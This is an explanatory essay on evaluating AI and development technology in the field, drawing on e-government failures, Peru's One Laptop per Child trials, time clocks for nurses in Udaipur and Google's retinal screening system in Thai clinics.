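# What field deployments of development technology reveal about evaluating AI outside the lab

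## Pilots, field deployment and what an evaluation can show

Development technology means the computers, phones and software that governments, aid agencies, charities and companies bring into poorer countries to improve health, schooling, farming or public administration. Its promoters usually begin with a pilot, a small and closely supported trial. Developers of artificial intelligence also get early evidence from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Field deployment comes later, when nurses, teachers or clerks use the system on their own equipment without a research team to keep it going. What can we expect at that point from a system that did well in a pilot or on a benchmark? The question is much older than current AI systems, and most of the evidence comes from earlier technologies.

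### The design-reality gap

Much of the writing on why such projects fail starts from the work of Richard Heeks, who studies information systems at the University of Manchester. His cases come mainly from e-government, the use of information technology in public administration. Designers build a system on assumptions about the place where it will run, such as what information the staff value, how they make decisions and what machines they own. Heeks (2003), in *eGovernment in Africa*, compares those assumptions with conditions at the site and argues that the risk of failure grows with the gap between them. He rates the gap as low, medium or high on seven dimensions: information, technology, daily work processes, people's objectives and values, staff numbers and skills, management systems, and other resources, chiefly time and money.

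One of his cases, a scientific information system for a Ministry of Fisheries in East Africa, had gaps on four of the seven. On information, the designers assumed that officials would value formal strategic data, but the officials relied on informal reports and gut feeling. On processes, the designers expected structured decision-making, but decisions were personal and often political. On objectives and values, the designers worked in a scientific setting that prized rules and logic, while self-interest and hidden agendas prevailed in the ministry. On management systems, they assumed the ministry had structures for strategic planning, which it did not. The system would have passed a purely technical test because the software produced its information, but decision makers ignored that information.

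*E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries* (Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka, 2021), a review of 64 studies, gives examples for two more dimensions. The example for technology is a smart card project that Thailand launched in 2003 and abandoned in 2006, after producing cards that nobody could use electronically. The example for other resources is a revenue system that the South African municipality of eThekwini began in 2003 and finished in 2016, 666 percent over budget. An example for staffing and skills is a successful intranet that Johannesburg's metropolitan council built with developers who already had the skills the design required. According to Heeks, the project also ran mostly on machines the council owned, grew cheaply in small steps and suited the ambitions of senior politicians. The council later extended the intranet to community leaders.

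*Causes of E-Government Success and Failure* (Heeks, 2003) describes three archetypal situations in which large gaps between design and reality tend to open. In the first, designers who think in terms of machinery and rational procedure build a system for an organization shaped by people and politics. In the second, a public office adopts a system built for private firms. In the third, one country imports a design made for another, as Ghana's customs service did with software from a United Nations agency in Geneva. The software's designers had assumed a culture of compliance, and only a small minority of the service's departments used it.

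A project should not aim to eliminate the gap entirely, because its purpose is change and, as Heeks points out, a system that matched its surroundings exactly would change nothing. More change brings more possible benefit and more risk. The model is useful for finding out, before launch, which changes a design requires of the site and whether the project needs them. In *Transitioning Information and Communication Technology for Development (ICTD) Projects*, Walton (2011) describes doing this for a microfinance lender in Kyrgyzstan. The plan called for desktop computers, but Walton learned from loan officers that they recorded client details in clients' homes and workplaces. With desktops, poor rural borrowers would have had to travel to the office, or the officers would have had to enter everything twice. FCDO's *Lessons from the frontier of AI in international development*, the British foreign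 ministry's summary of its own technology trials, gives an example from Brazil. The designers of ALICE, an AI system that looks for suspicious public purchases, made it flag only as many cases as human auditors could act on.

Heeks's model works better as a checklist than as a theory of failure. Its ratings are judgments, and an analyst who makes them after a project has collapsed will nearly always find a gap. Masiero argues in *The Origins of Failure* that Heeks sorts gaps by type but does not explain why designers left them there. General warnings are also of limited help. Walton followed seven Indian projects, all led by professional researchers, from research into use. Many of the leaders had expected trust to matter but still ran into credibility problems they had not foreseen.

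### How often projects fail

Heeks distinguishes three outcomes. In a total failure, the organization either never uses the system or abandons it at once. In a partial failure, the project misses major goals or has serious unwanted effects; this includes systems that work for a year and then lapse. In a success, most of the groups involved reach their main goals without serious harm. His best-known estimate, from the 2003 working paper *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, is that 35 percent of e-government projects in developing countries are total failures, 50 percent are partial failures and 15 percent are successes.

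People have cited these figures more widely than the evidence justifies. Heeks's *Information Technology, Government and Development* (1998) gave a failure rate of up to 80 percent and called it a "guesstimate". His survey of eleven African projects found two total failures, nine partial failures and no successes, and he described the evidence as "not strong", partly because even aid donors rarely published evaluations. A World Bank official repeated the 35, 50 and 15 percent split at a seminar in Bangalore, and Rediff's *85% e-gov plans have failed* (2004) reported it as the Bank's own estimate. Since the numbers are identical, they look borrowed rather than independently measured. Heeks and Stanforth's *Understanding e-government project trajectories from an actor-network perspective* (2007) lists published failure estimates from 60 to 85 percent, and Masiero notes that the survey data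 reflect their time and place and that nobody has produced newer data.

The middle category, partial failure, is also very broad. It includes both a system that pleased managers but embittered junior clerks and one that almost nobody used. We can safely conclude that disappointment was common in the 1990s and early 2000s. But the figures cannot be used to estimate an AI project's chances today, or to show that poor countries do worse than rich ones. The same World Bank official said that the United States and Europe had equally sad statistics.

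### Pilotitis and Uganda's halt

Heeks's 1998 list of failures includes the successful pilot that nobody can reproduce on a larger scale. Development workers call the buildup of such pilots "pilotitis". Morgan Fairless, who writes on development policy, defines it as the uncoordinated spread of proof-of-concept pilots that do not scale, whatever their results.

Uganda is the standard example of pilots that fail to scale. As mobile phones spread, agencies and charities tested text-message reporting, diagnostic apps and medicine checks, each largely on its own. A World Bank blog post mapped more than 50 electronic-health pilots in the country and predicted that most would never get past the pilot stage because nobody had designed them to expand. FCDO counts more than 80 mobile-health applications in 2008 and says that none reached national scale or shared data with another. These counts don't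 measure how many of the pilots worked.

In January 2012 Uganda's Ministry of Health halted new electronic-health projects, subject to certain administrative approvals, until it had written comprehensive policy guidelines. The order (ADM 45/273/01) left existing services alone, according to James Zere, who wrote about it for the Ugandan health-rights organization CEHURD and traces it to unsettled legal questions. *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment*, an article in the Pan African Medical Journal, also dates the order to 2012 but attributes it to uncoordinated pilots. It says the government wanted stronger oversight so that public and donor money would do the most good. A technologist at UNICEF Uganda welcomed the order in ICTworks' *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*, saying that large aid agencies would have to stop budgeting for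 their own branded software.

More than a decade after the halt, the ministry was again promising to end pilotitis. ICTworks doubted the promise in *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (2023) because the government had announced such a moratorium before. Something similar may be happening with AI. Fairless cites a survey of community-health-worker programs run by non-governmental organizations, in which around 60 percent used an AI tool and one program out of 28 reported meaningful integration with the public health system. A later round documented 44 programs, few of which were being rigorously evaluated.

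### Technology as an amplifier

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped to found Microsoft's research laboratory in Bangalore, has a more general explanation for why technology looks better in pilots than in ordinary use. In the paper *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011) and the book *Geek Heresy* (2015), he argues that technology amplifies the capacity and intent that people and institutions already have, and cannot substitute for them where they are missing. People therefore benefit unequally, because they differ in their access to the technology, their skill and support in using it, and their desire to use it as its sponsors intended. A pilot usually takes place in a willing school or clinic with engineers on call, so the technology has more to amplify than it would at an ordinary site. When Peru gave laptops to rural schools, for example, there was no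 measurable gain in mathematics or reading.

M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-money service, is an awkward case for Toyama's claim that technology amplifies existing capacity and intent. Fairless credits it with a massive expansion of financial inclusion without reliance on large financial institutions or bank accounts, which looks like technology filling in for an institution that most Kenyans could not reach. Toyama's defenders can reply that Kenyans were already trading phone airtime as a kind of money, so the intent was there to amplify. But anyone who looks for capacity and intent only after seeing the result can explain any success or failure by their presence or absence. Testing the claim requires measuring staff numbers, skills and motives beforehand and using them to predict where a system will work.

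### Three kinds of validity

Researchers distinguish three kinds of validity when judging what conclusions a result supports. A study has internal validity if its answer is correct for the people and conditions studied. It has external validity if that answer holds for other people, places or times. A score has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure.

A pilot can fail on any kind of validity. If the clinics that volunteer for a new diagnostic tool were improving anyway, a before-and-after comparison lacks internal validity because it overstates the tool's effect. If the comparison is sound but the researchers supplied the tablets and repaired them overnight, external validity is in doubt because the result may not carry over to a clinic that must do its own repairs. Benchmarks are weakest on construct validity. A medical examination question states the relevant facts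 in one paragraph, but a patient may leave out the fact that matters, so a model's score on such questions is only indirect evidence of how it would perform with patients.

Uptake, the share of people who use a system and how much they use it, can also be a poor measure of benefit. Masiero interviewed 126 people about the computerized ration-card system in the Indian state of Kerala, part of a program that sells subsidized food to poor households. The system worked and reached a critical mass of users, but the project still missed its objectives because its design did not fit the program's purpose.

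### Four ways the data can change

For AI systems, much of the problem of external validity is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. FCDO mentions an early pilot that applied computer vision to tuberculosis diagnosis among South African miners. A similar model might be built to predict tuberculosis (the outcome, y) from miners' chest X-rays (the input, x), then moved to a general clinic in a town.

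The distribution of input images, P(x), may shift. The clinic's X-ray machine may be older, or its operator may position patients differently, so the model receives images unlike those in its training data.

The share of people who have the disease, P(y), may also change, and this can make a model's alarms less reliable even if it reads every image as well as before. Suppose it catches 90 percent of tuberculosis cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 miners of whom 200 are ill, it flags 180 correctly and 80 wrongly, so 69 percent of its alarms are real. Among 1,000 townspeople of whom 20 are ill, it flags 18 correctly and 98 wrongly, so only about 16 percent of its alarms are real and the rest send healthy people for follow-up tests.

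A change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y|x), is harder to detect. Miners often have lungs scarred by silica dust. A shadow that usually means dust disease in a miner may more often mean tuberculosis in a shopkeeper, so the same image calls for a different diagnosis. Detecting this change requires testing the patients, because the images alone don't show it.

Lastly, users change their behavior in response to the system. Nurses may stop ordering sputum tests for anyone the model clears, or learn to dismiss its alarms after a week of false ones. No stored dataset contains these reactions, since they begin with deployment. Detecting them requires a deployment-context evaluation, which tests the system with the users, devices, connections, languages and institutions it will have in use.

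### Trials, offers and ordinary conditions

A randomized trial assigns people or groups by chance to receive or not receive something. Random assignment makes the two sides alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so if they later differ by more than luck would produce, the thing assigned caused the difference. Researchers often assign whole schools or clinics because colleagues in the same building share tools and advice.

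Many people who receive an offer of a technology never take it up. The intention-to-treat effect counts them all the same: it is the average outcome of everyone in the group that got the offer, minus the average outcome of the group that did not. When the offer does nothing for those who ignore it and the comparison group has no access, the arithmetic is simple:

intention-to-treat effect = uptake × effect on those who use it

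If a tutoring program raises its users' test scores by 0.20 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores are spread) and 30 percent of pupils use it, the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average across all pupils offered the program, is 0.06 SD. A ministry would get that average gain by offering the program to every school under the same conditions. Comparing users with non-users among the pupils offered the program would be misleading, because those who log in are likely to be keener.

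An efficacy trial tests whether something works under ideal conditions, with trained staff, working equipment and close supervision, while an effectiveness trial tests whether it works under ordinary conditions. Even a perfectly randomized trial can show only efficacy if it is run under ideal conditions. The result also depends on which outcomes the researchers measure. Process outcomes, such as better clinical notes, are quicker to measure than final outcomes, such as fewer deaths, but they may improve even when final outcomes do not.

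Trials are slow, and Fairless notes that AI models improve faster than journals publish. He does not think every application needs a trial, and suggests that measuring intermediate outcomes and running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users, can fill some of the gaps. He also points to a joint guide from the Center for Global Development, the Agency Fund and IDinsight, which divides evaluation into four levels, from the model's answers to its effect on people's lives. Trials are also scarce outside poor countries. A 2024 review that Fairless cites covered more than 900 AI-enabled medical devices approved in the United States. Barely half had a clinical performance study, and 2 percent had a randomized trial.

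## School laptops in Peru and time clocks for nurses in India

Peru's school laptops are among the few deployments that have been tested in a trial. Economists compared schools that received the laptops with schools that did not, first after 15 months and then over ten years. In Udaipur, a district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, another group ran a randomized trial of time clocks meant to get government nurses to come to work. Neither project involved AI, and the equipment mostly worked in both. The laptops did not raise test scores in either comparison. The clocks raised attendance sharply, but the gain disappeared within about 16 months.

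### The laptop and the theory behind it

A team at the MIT Media Lab announced One Laptop per Child in 2005, promising a $100 computer for children in poor regions. Governments paid about $200. The XO laptop was light and sturdy, needed little power, and ran Linux with its own interface. Peru's government chose 39 applications for it, including a word processor, puzzles, music programs and three programming environments, and added about 200 e-books. Each laptop cost nearly half of the roughly $438 that Peru was then spending per primary pupil each year, according to *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012).

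The One Laptop per Child Foundation expected children with a connected laptop to become engaged in their own education and to learn by exploring, making things and sharing them. Its five principles were that children own the laptops, that the children are between 6 and 12 years old, that every child and teacher gets a laptop, that the machines connect to a local network or the internet, and that the software is free and open source. Cristia and colleagues point out that the foundation's website offered little on what teachers should do or how the laptops would fit into lessons. Nicholas Negroponte, the project's founder, did not think this was an obstacle. OLPC News' *New Negropontism* quotes him telling a conference in 2010 that you can give a child a connected laptop and walk away.

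Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of One Laptop per Child, told the TED conference in 2006 that "the days of pilot projects are over" and that countries wanting to try a few thousand machines first could go to the back of the line, according to OLPC News' *One Laptop Per Child and Premature Scaling*. The project therefore measured progress by the number of laptops delivered. By early 2012 it had delivered more than two million in 36 countries, including 902,000 in Peru, its largest program. Evidence on learning was thin and contradictory. A study of 26 schools in Nepal found no effect on mathematics and a negative effect on language, while a study of 27 schools in Uruguay found gains in both. Neither study assigned the laptops at random.

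Peru began with 40,000 laptops in about 500 schools in 2008. Oscar Becerra, the education official who ran the program, told The Christian Science Monitor that the government had decided to start with "the poorest and the most remote" places (*Logistics unhinge Peru's laptop dreams*, 2013). At first the ministry favored schools with electricity and an internet connection. Most of the remaining poor schools turned out to have no internet, so it dropped that requirement and kept the one for electricity. The program thus gave up connectivity, one of the foundation's five principles, before most of the laptops had arrived.

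### Results after 15 months

The first randomized evaluation covered 318 rural primary schools. *Technology and child development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017) found that after about 15 months, the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil and the comparison schools had 0.12. In the 2012 version of the study, 82 percent of pupils in laptop schools said they had used a computer at school in the previous week, compared with 26 percent in the comparison schools. For use at home, the figures were 42 and 4 percent.

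Scores in mathematics and language did not change. The estimated effect on the average of the two was 0.003 SD, and the sample was large enough to rule out a gain above 0.11 SD. Enrollment, attendance, homework time, motivation and reading habits did not change either. The result for reading is perhaps the most surprising, since each laptop held 200 books and only 26 percent of children in the comparison schools had more than five at home. Pupils reported reading an average of three books on the laptop since they got it.

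The results for general cognitive skills looked better. In 2012 the researchers reported gains of about 0.11 SD on tests such as completing visual patterns and listing words that begin with a given letter, which they equated with five months of normal development. The statistical support was weak, and by 2017 they described the evidence as inconclusive. But the 2012 report had given the program's defenders a result to cite. *Oscar Becerra's Letter to the Editors of The Economist* complained that the magazine had played down the cognitive gains and the rise in computer use, and said that better test scores had not been the program's primary goal. Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2025), in *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?*, call learning "a critical goal", since only 14 percent of Peru's second graders met the national standard in mathematics in 2009. Such a dispute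 is hard to settle after the money is spent. If the ministry had named a final outcome and a minimum gain before it ordered the laptops, both sides would have had to accept the same test.

### Results after ten years

The first study's 15 months may have been too short. Teachers might need years to learn how to use the laptops, and children might benefit later, in secondary school. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities in 531 rural primary schools, using school records and national examinations up to 2019. It used different schools from the first study because the government had given laptops to that study's comparison schools once it ended in 2011. Both samples came from the same random draw.

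Schools did not get better at using the laptops. Second-grade examination results from 2009 to 2016 rule out average gains above 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading, and they show no upward trend. About 87 percent of pupils in the comparison schools moved up a grade each year, and the share was 1 percentage point lower in schools with the laptops. This could be a small but real harm, although VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), a summary of the study, notes that the difference is only just significant at the 10 percent level after the researchers adjust for testing several outcomes.

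In eighth grade, children from the laptop schools had scores similar to those of children from the other schools. The researchers also found no significant effect on whether they finished primary school, finished secondary school or enrolled in a university. The university comparison is a weak test because only 6 percent of the pupils went on to higher education.

Cueto and colleagues changed their conclusion about school completion between versions, although their estimate for primary school hardly changed. In the abstract of the October 2024 working paper, they wrote that pupils with laptops were less likely to complete primary and secondary school on time, by an estimated 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points. The 2025 abstract reports no significant effects on completion. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, their 2026 summary, puts the drop in on-time primary completion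 at 2.1 points but adds that the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The later wording is sounder, because a study that tests many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance. The working paper gave these two a q-value of 0.134, which means that a researcher who accepted every result at least this strong should expect about 13 percent of them to be false. In both versions, they found that the laptops did not change how many children eventually finished primary school.

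The later comparison is less reliable than the one at 15 months because the gap in laptop access narrowed. Comparison schools began to receive some laptops in 2011 and had 0.4 per pupil by 2019, while machines in the laptop schools broke or went missing from 2014. This would shrink any difference the laptops made, but it is probably not enough to mask a large effect, because the findings are the same for the older pupils, who were in school when the gap was widest.

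### Where the chain broke

A laptop can raise a child's test scores only if it reaches the child and keeps working, the child uses it, lessons change, and its activities relate to what the school is trying to teach. The evaluations contain evidence on each step.

The hardware held up fairly well in the schools of the first study. Thirteen percent of laptops broke down at some point, about half of those were repaired, and 0.3 percent of laptops were stolen. *Ambitious laptop program gets mixed grades* (Bajak, 2012), an Associated Press report, described worse conditions elsewhere, with software bugs that nobody fixed and schools that had no electricity. The researchers had largely excluded schools without electricity from their study.

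According to usage logs that the first study's team copied from the laptops, nearly half of pupils had started four or more sessions in the previous week, and a session lasted about 40 minutes, but 15 percent of pupils had not used the machine at all. Only about 40 percent took the laptop home in a given week, although national policy allowed it. The ministry would not replace lost or badly damaged machines, so some principals kept the laptops locked up at school. Some parents preferred this because they believed they would have to pay for any damage.

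Most of the expected benefit was lost because lessons barely changed. In 2013 the follow-up team surveyed 140 of the schools in its study. In the comparison schools, 28 percent of teachers had received training on the XO, and the share was 35 percentage points higher in the laptop schools. The full course lasted one week. Yet teachers in the laptop schools were not significantly more skilled with the XO, ordinary computers or the internet. They reported using computers in class only 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in the comparison schools, who used them for 3.7 hours. Specialists visited the laptop schools slightly more often, but mainly to repair and maintain the machines.

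The laptops' content also had little to do with the examinations. Standard applications such as word processing made up about 45 percent of the programs pupils opened, games 18 percent and music 14 percent. The laptops had no software tied directly to the mathematics and language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions about which activities to use for which lessons. After four years, pupils' clearest gain was in operating the XO itself, where they scored 0.4 SD higher. Their skill with ordinary computers rose by less than half as much, a gain that was only marginally significant, and their internet skills did not improve. The follow-up also found no overall gain in cognitive skills.

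Most of the children had no internet and many could not take the laptop home, so supporters can argue that Peru never tried the real program. Cristia and colleagues estimated the effect if every child took the laptop home, assuming that the whole effect came from home use. The estimate is only 0.01 SD, but its standard error is 0.14, so a gain of more than 0.2 SD remains possible. Internet access may matter more. Lakdawala and colleagues, cited in the follow-up paper, found that Peruvian schools gained 0.06 to 0.11 SD in the five years after they got a connection. However, that study was not a randomized trial, and a separate experiment in Lima found no short-term gain from laptops with internet access at home. The trials settle the value of the program Peru actually ran, but they do not show that computers cannot help pupils. Programs built around tutoring software have often done better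 than hardware alone.

In a test of an AI tutor, a correct answer from the model is like a laptop that switches on, and a high number of active users is like the 82 percent of pupils in Peru who had used a computer that week. Peru's laptops worked and were heavily used, but they produced no gain in learning. The best early warning would probably have been a measure of how many hours of teaching the laptops changed each week, and what those hours covered. A ministry could have found this out in one school year by reading the logs and sitting in on lessons in a few dozen ordinary schools. This would not have given a precise estimate of the effect on learning, but an extra 0.8 hours a week gave little reason to expect a large one.

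### Time clocks for nurses

In Udaipur, the time clocks changed nurses' behavior immediately. The Indian government runs small rural clinics called subcenters, each staffed by a nurse who provides first aid, prenatal care and other basic treatment. Field workers who checked them every week in 2002 and 2003 found them closed 56 percent of the time, and the nurse was on duty nearby in only 12 percent of those cases. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an attempt by the government and Seva Mandir, a local non-profit, to reduce these absences.

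Seva Mandir installed machines that stamped the date and time, each in a locked case and protected by a password to prevent tampering. The nurse had to sign and stamp a register fixed to the clinic wall three times a day, at 9 a.m., around midday and at 3 p.m. In 33 randomly chosen clinics with a single nurse, Seva Mandir monitored attendance on Mondays, when the district had ordered all nurses to stay in their clinics. Another 39 similar clinics served as the comparison. In clinics with two nurses, it monitored the second nurse three days a week at 16 sites, with 12 others as the comparison.

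The clocks recorded attendance, and the district's chief medical officer provided the incentive by announcing penalties in February 2006. A nurse absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and a second such month would bring suspension. Seva Mandir collected the registers, counted the absences and sent the results to the larger health center that supervised the nurse, which was supposed to deduct the pay. That center also decided which absences to excuse for legitimate reasons, such as a vaccination round or an official meeting, and an excused day counted as a day present.

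The researchers measured attendance by sending people to the clinics unannounced to photograph the nurse if they could find her, rather than by relying on the clocks. Between May and October 2006, nurses in single-nurse clinics were present on 59 percent of monitored days, against 30 percent in the comparison clinics. The size of this early effect is uncertain, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, partly because checks on the comparison clinics began only in September. From November 2006 to June 2007, attendance was 43 percent in both groups. By July, the monitored nurses were, if anything, less likely to be at work on a Monday than the unmonitored ones.

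### How the exemptions undid the scheme

As the nurses' actual attendance collapsed, the number of absences in the official registers stayed about the same. The registers listed the additional missed days as "exempt" days or as days when the machine was out of order.

Nurses were responsible for many of the broken machines. A nurse with a faulty clock did not have to stamp until somebody repaired or replaced it, and nobody could do that if she was never at the clinic. Some machines looked as if a person had thrown them against a wall, and nurses told Seva Mandir that they would do this. Seva Mandir could address this weakness in the design, and from September 2007 it required nurses to hand in a broken machine at a nearby office and collect it within three days.

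The exemptions were harder to deal with because they needed the cooperation of the nurses' supervisors. Suppose a month has four monitored Mondays and a nurse comes to work on one. She has missed 75 percent of them and loses three days' pay. If her supervisor excuses two of the absences, the register shows her missing only 25 percent, and she loses nothing. Banerjee and colleagues asked the health centers for their own lists of exempt days, but the officials would not share them. The researchers could establish that official meetings had not become more frequent. The increase was in reported field work, such as surveys and immunization, which nobody could check.

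The health administration undermined its own scheme because its medical officers were under pressure from both the district head and the nurses. The district head had proposed the scheme, so the officers below him could hardly refuse it, but they had to face angry nurses every day. Openly asking to cancel it would have been embarrassing, because it only required nurses to turn up half the time. Excusing absences was easier, and since the officers had followed every rule on paper, the district head had no grounds to discipline anyone.

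Patients did not object either. Clinic visits did not rise even in the months when the nurses came to work, and an open clinic had fewer than one patient at any moment on average. The researchers suggest that people may have given up on public clinics, needed more time to notice the change, or not wanted the care on offer. Many villagers distrusted the nurses and suspected them of caring only about sterilizing people. Even at its best, the scheme improved nurse attendance, a process outcome, with no sign that more people got care.

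### The camera scheme for teachers

In September 2003, more than two years before the district announced the nurses' penalties, Seva Mandir began a similar program for teachers in its one-teacher village schools in the same district, and there the effect lasted. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) report in *Incentives Work* that monitoring teachers with cameras and tying their pay to attendance cut absence by 21 percentage points and raised pupils' test scores by 0.17 SD.

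In a 2011 manuscript of the article, Duflo and colleagues explain the rules. Seva Mandir gave a camera with a tamper-proof clock to the teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. If d is the number of days that counted in a month, the teacher earned, in rupees:

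monthly pay = 500 + 50 × (d − 10), or 500 if d is 10 or less

Teachers at 56 comparison schools got a flat 1,000 rupees and a reminder to attend. Over 30 months of unannounced visits, teachers with cameras were absent 21 percent of the time and the others 42 percent. Children in the camera schools came as regularly as those in the comparison schools when school was open, so they received about 30 percent more teaching. By February 2006, 26 percent of them had moved on to a government school, against 16 percent in the comparison group. Four years after the scheme began, teacher attendance was still higher with cameras (72 percent) than without (61 percent), although the difference had narrowed.

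The pay formula let the researchers separate the effect of the money from the effect of being watched. A teacher who had worked only five days by the 21st of the month could no longer earn a bonus, so coming to school brought no extra pay until the next month, though the camera kept recording. Teachers in this position stayed away at the end of the month and came back at the start of the next, while those already earning the bonus showed no such jump. Daily monitoring by itself therefore seems to have done little. Similarly, the nurses' attendance fell after the penalties stopped, even though the clocks stayed on the walls.

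The two schemes differed in who could excuse an absence. Seva Mandir employed the teachers, checked the photographs and paid the salaries by formula. Teachers complained that a day of four hours and 55 minutes did not count, which suggests that exceptions were rare. For the nurses, Seva Mandir kept the records, but a government office controlled their pay. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from the research network behind both trials, concludes that such incentives quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply them.

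That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond what the trials tested. They did not assign the enforcing institution at random, and the schemes also differed in the job, the employer and the form of the incentive, since the teachers could earn a bonus and the nurses could only lose pay. Job security is another possible explanation, because Seva Mandir's teachers were on short contracts while many of the nurses had permanent government posts. But the second nurses in the two-nurse clinics were on yearly contracts, and the effect on their attendance had also vanished by July 2007, which makes the institution a better explanation than the contract. Removing discretion, as J-PAL advises, would also have meant docking the pay of nurses who really were out vaccinating children.

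Many AI systems, like the time clocks, depend on people to act on what they record. A model may flag a suspicious payment, a missed follow-up visit or a health worker who seems to be inventing data, but somebody with authority has to act on the flag, week after week, and may have good reasons not to. A six-month trial in Udaipur would have found that time clocks double attendance, which was true for those six months. Before launch, an evaluator could have asked who would have to impose the fines, what problems this would cause them, and who could waive the fines. After launch, the evaluator should have tracked the share of absences excused and the share that led to a deduction, and used unannounced visits to check attendance independently of the clocks. Seva Mandir was sending the chief medical officer graphs of the rising number of exempt days, but the exemptions continued.

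## Eye-disease screening in Thai clinics

Unlike Peru's laptops, Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had good evidence behind it before it reached Thai clinics. On photographs from Thailand's screening program, it had missed far fewer cases than the people who normally read them. Nurses in eleven clinics began using it in late 2018. Its readings were about as accurate as the earlier test had suggested, but it gave no reading for more than a fifth of the photographs, and slow internet connections made patients wait longer.

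### Reading a retinal photograph

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak or close up, and in the most advanced stage, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow. Patients often notice nothing until the damage is serious. Brant, Singh and colleagues note in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) that about half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years. Laser treatment and injected drugs make blindness much less likely.

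Screening is meant to find the disease while treatment can still help. A nurse photographs the retina, and a trained reader grades the picture on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The reader also looks for macular edema, which is swelling at the center of the retina. Patients with moderate or worse retinopathy, or with edema, should see an eye doctor. Researchers describe the more urgent cases (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or edema) as "vision-threatening."

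Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Most patients live 100 kilometers or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work. In 2013 the health ministry set up a national program to screen 60 percent of diabetic patients, but it has screened fewer than 50 percent each year. In the clinics that Google later studied, nurses emailed normal-looking eye photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then typically waited another week or two for the results. Most nurses felt they could spot the disease but not grade it. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) quotes one nurse as saying, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

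Google trained its system, a neural network, on more than 130,000 photographs from the United States and India. For each new photograph, the network produces a score between 0 and 1 for every grade of retinopathy, for edema, and for gradability, meaning whether the picture is good enough to judge. The developers choose thresholds that turn these scores into decisions. With a strict gradability threshold, the system grades only clear pictures, which makes its grades more reliable but leaves more patients without a result.

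### The test on archived photographs

Before the clinics got the system, Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues tested it on photographs the Thai program already had on file (*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2018). The photographs came from 7,517 patients in all 13 health regions and were taken with at least six makes of camera. In each region, the researchers compared the system with the program's grader, who might be an ophthalmologist, a nurse or a technician. Retinal specialists from Thailand, India and the United States settled the disagreements that mattered for referral.

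A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. For moderate or worse retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 97 percent and a specificity of 96 percent. The human graders had a sensitivity of 74 percent, with individual graders ranging from 41 to 95 percent, and a specificity of 98 percent. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, the graders would miss 26 cases and the system would miss 3. The system would also send about 39 healthy people to an eye doctor, compared with 16 for the graders.

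This was a better test than most AI models get. The researchers used patients from the country where the system was going, photographs from the cameras already in use, and the program's own staff for comparison. But the accuracy figures cover only 25,326 gradable images. The researchers started with 29,943 and left out 4,595, or 15 percent, because the system, the human grader or both had judged them too poor to grade. That makes sense when comparing the system with a human grader, since neither can be right or wrong about an image it does not grade, but a nurse still has to decide what to do with a patient whose image is ungradable.

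The researchers knew that poor photographs were common. They assumed that 20 percent of the images would be ungradable, close to what nurses later experienced, but they used this figure only to make the sample large enough. Poor photographs may also have been more common in ordinary screening than in the archive, because patients qualified only if they had pictures on file from both 2015 and 2017, and a nurse who could not get a usable picture may not have kept one.

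### Eleven clinics

Emma Beede, a user-experience researcher at Google, and her colleagues then studied the system in use. They visited eleven clinics regularly for eight months, watched nurses screen patients, and interviewed them before and after the system arrived. According to MediaPost's *Google Failed Healthcare Project Sends Developers Back To Drawing Board* (2020), the fieldwork ran from November 2018 to August 2019 in Pathum Thani, a province next to Bangkok, and Chiang Mai, in the north. A separate study measured the system's accuracy during the same period, so Beede's team could focus on the nurses and their patients.

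Some nurses hoped to learn from the system and get better at grading. Others wanted support against doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one said. These hopes had little to do with speed.

Lighting was the first obstacle. A retinal camera works best in a dark room, where the pupil widens, but many clinics had no suitable room, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a rejection rate of 8 to 39 percent for the Thai work. If that range reflects differences between clinics, an average would be a poor guide to the rate at any one clinic.

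Under the original rules, a patient with an ungradable photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This could mean a long trip and a lost day's wages, and *AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) adds the distress of an unnecessary referral. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a photograph in which they could see no sign of disease. They retook it or tried to edit it, which lengthened the visit. Some discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral would be hard on them, as NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports. This can distort an accuracy study, since the patients whom nurses discouraged may have differed from those who joined.

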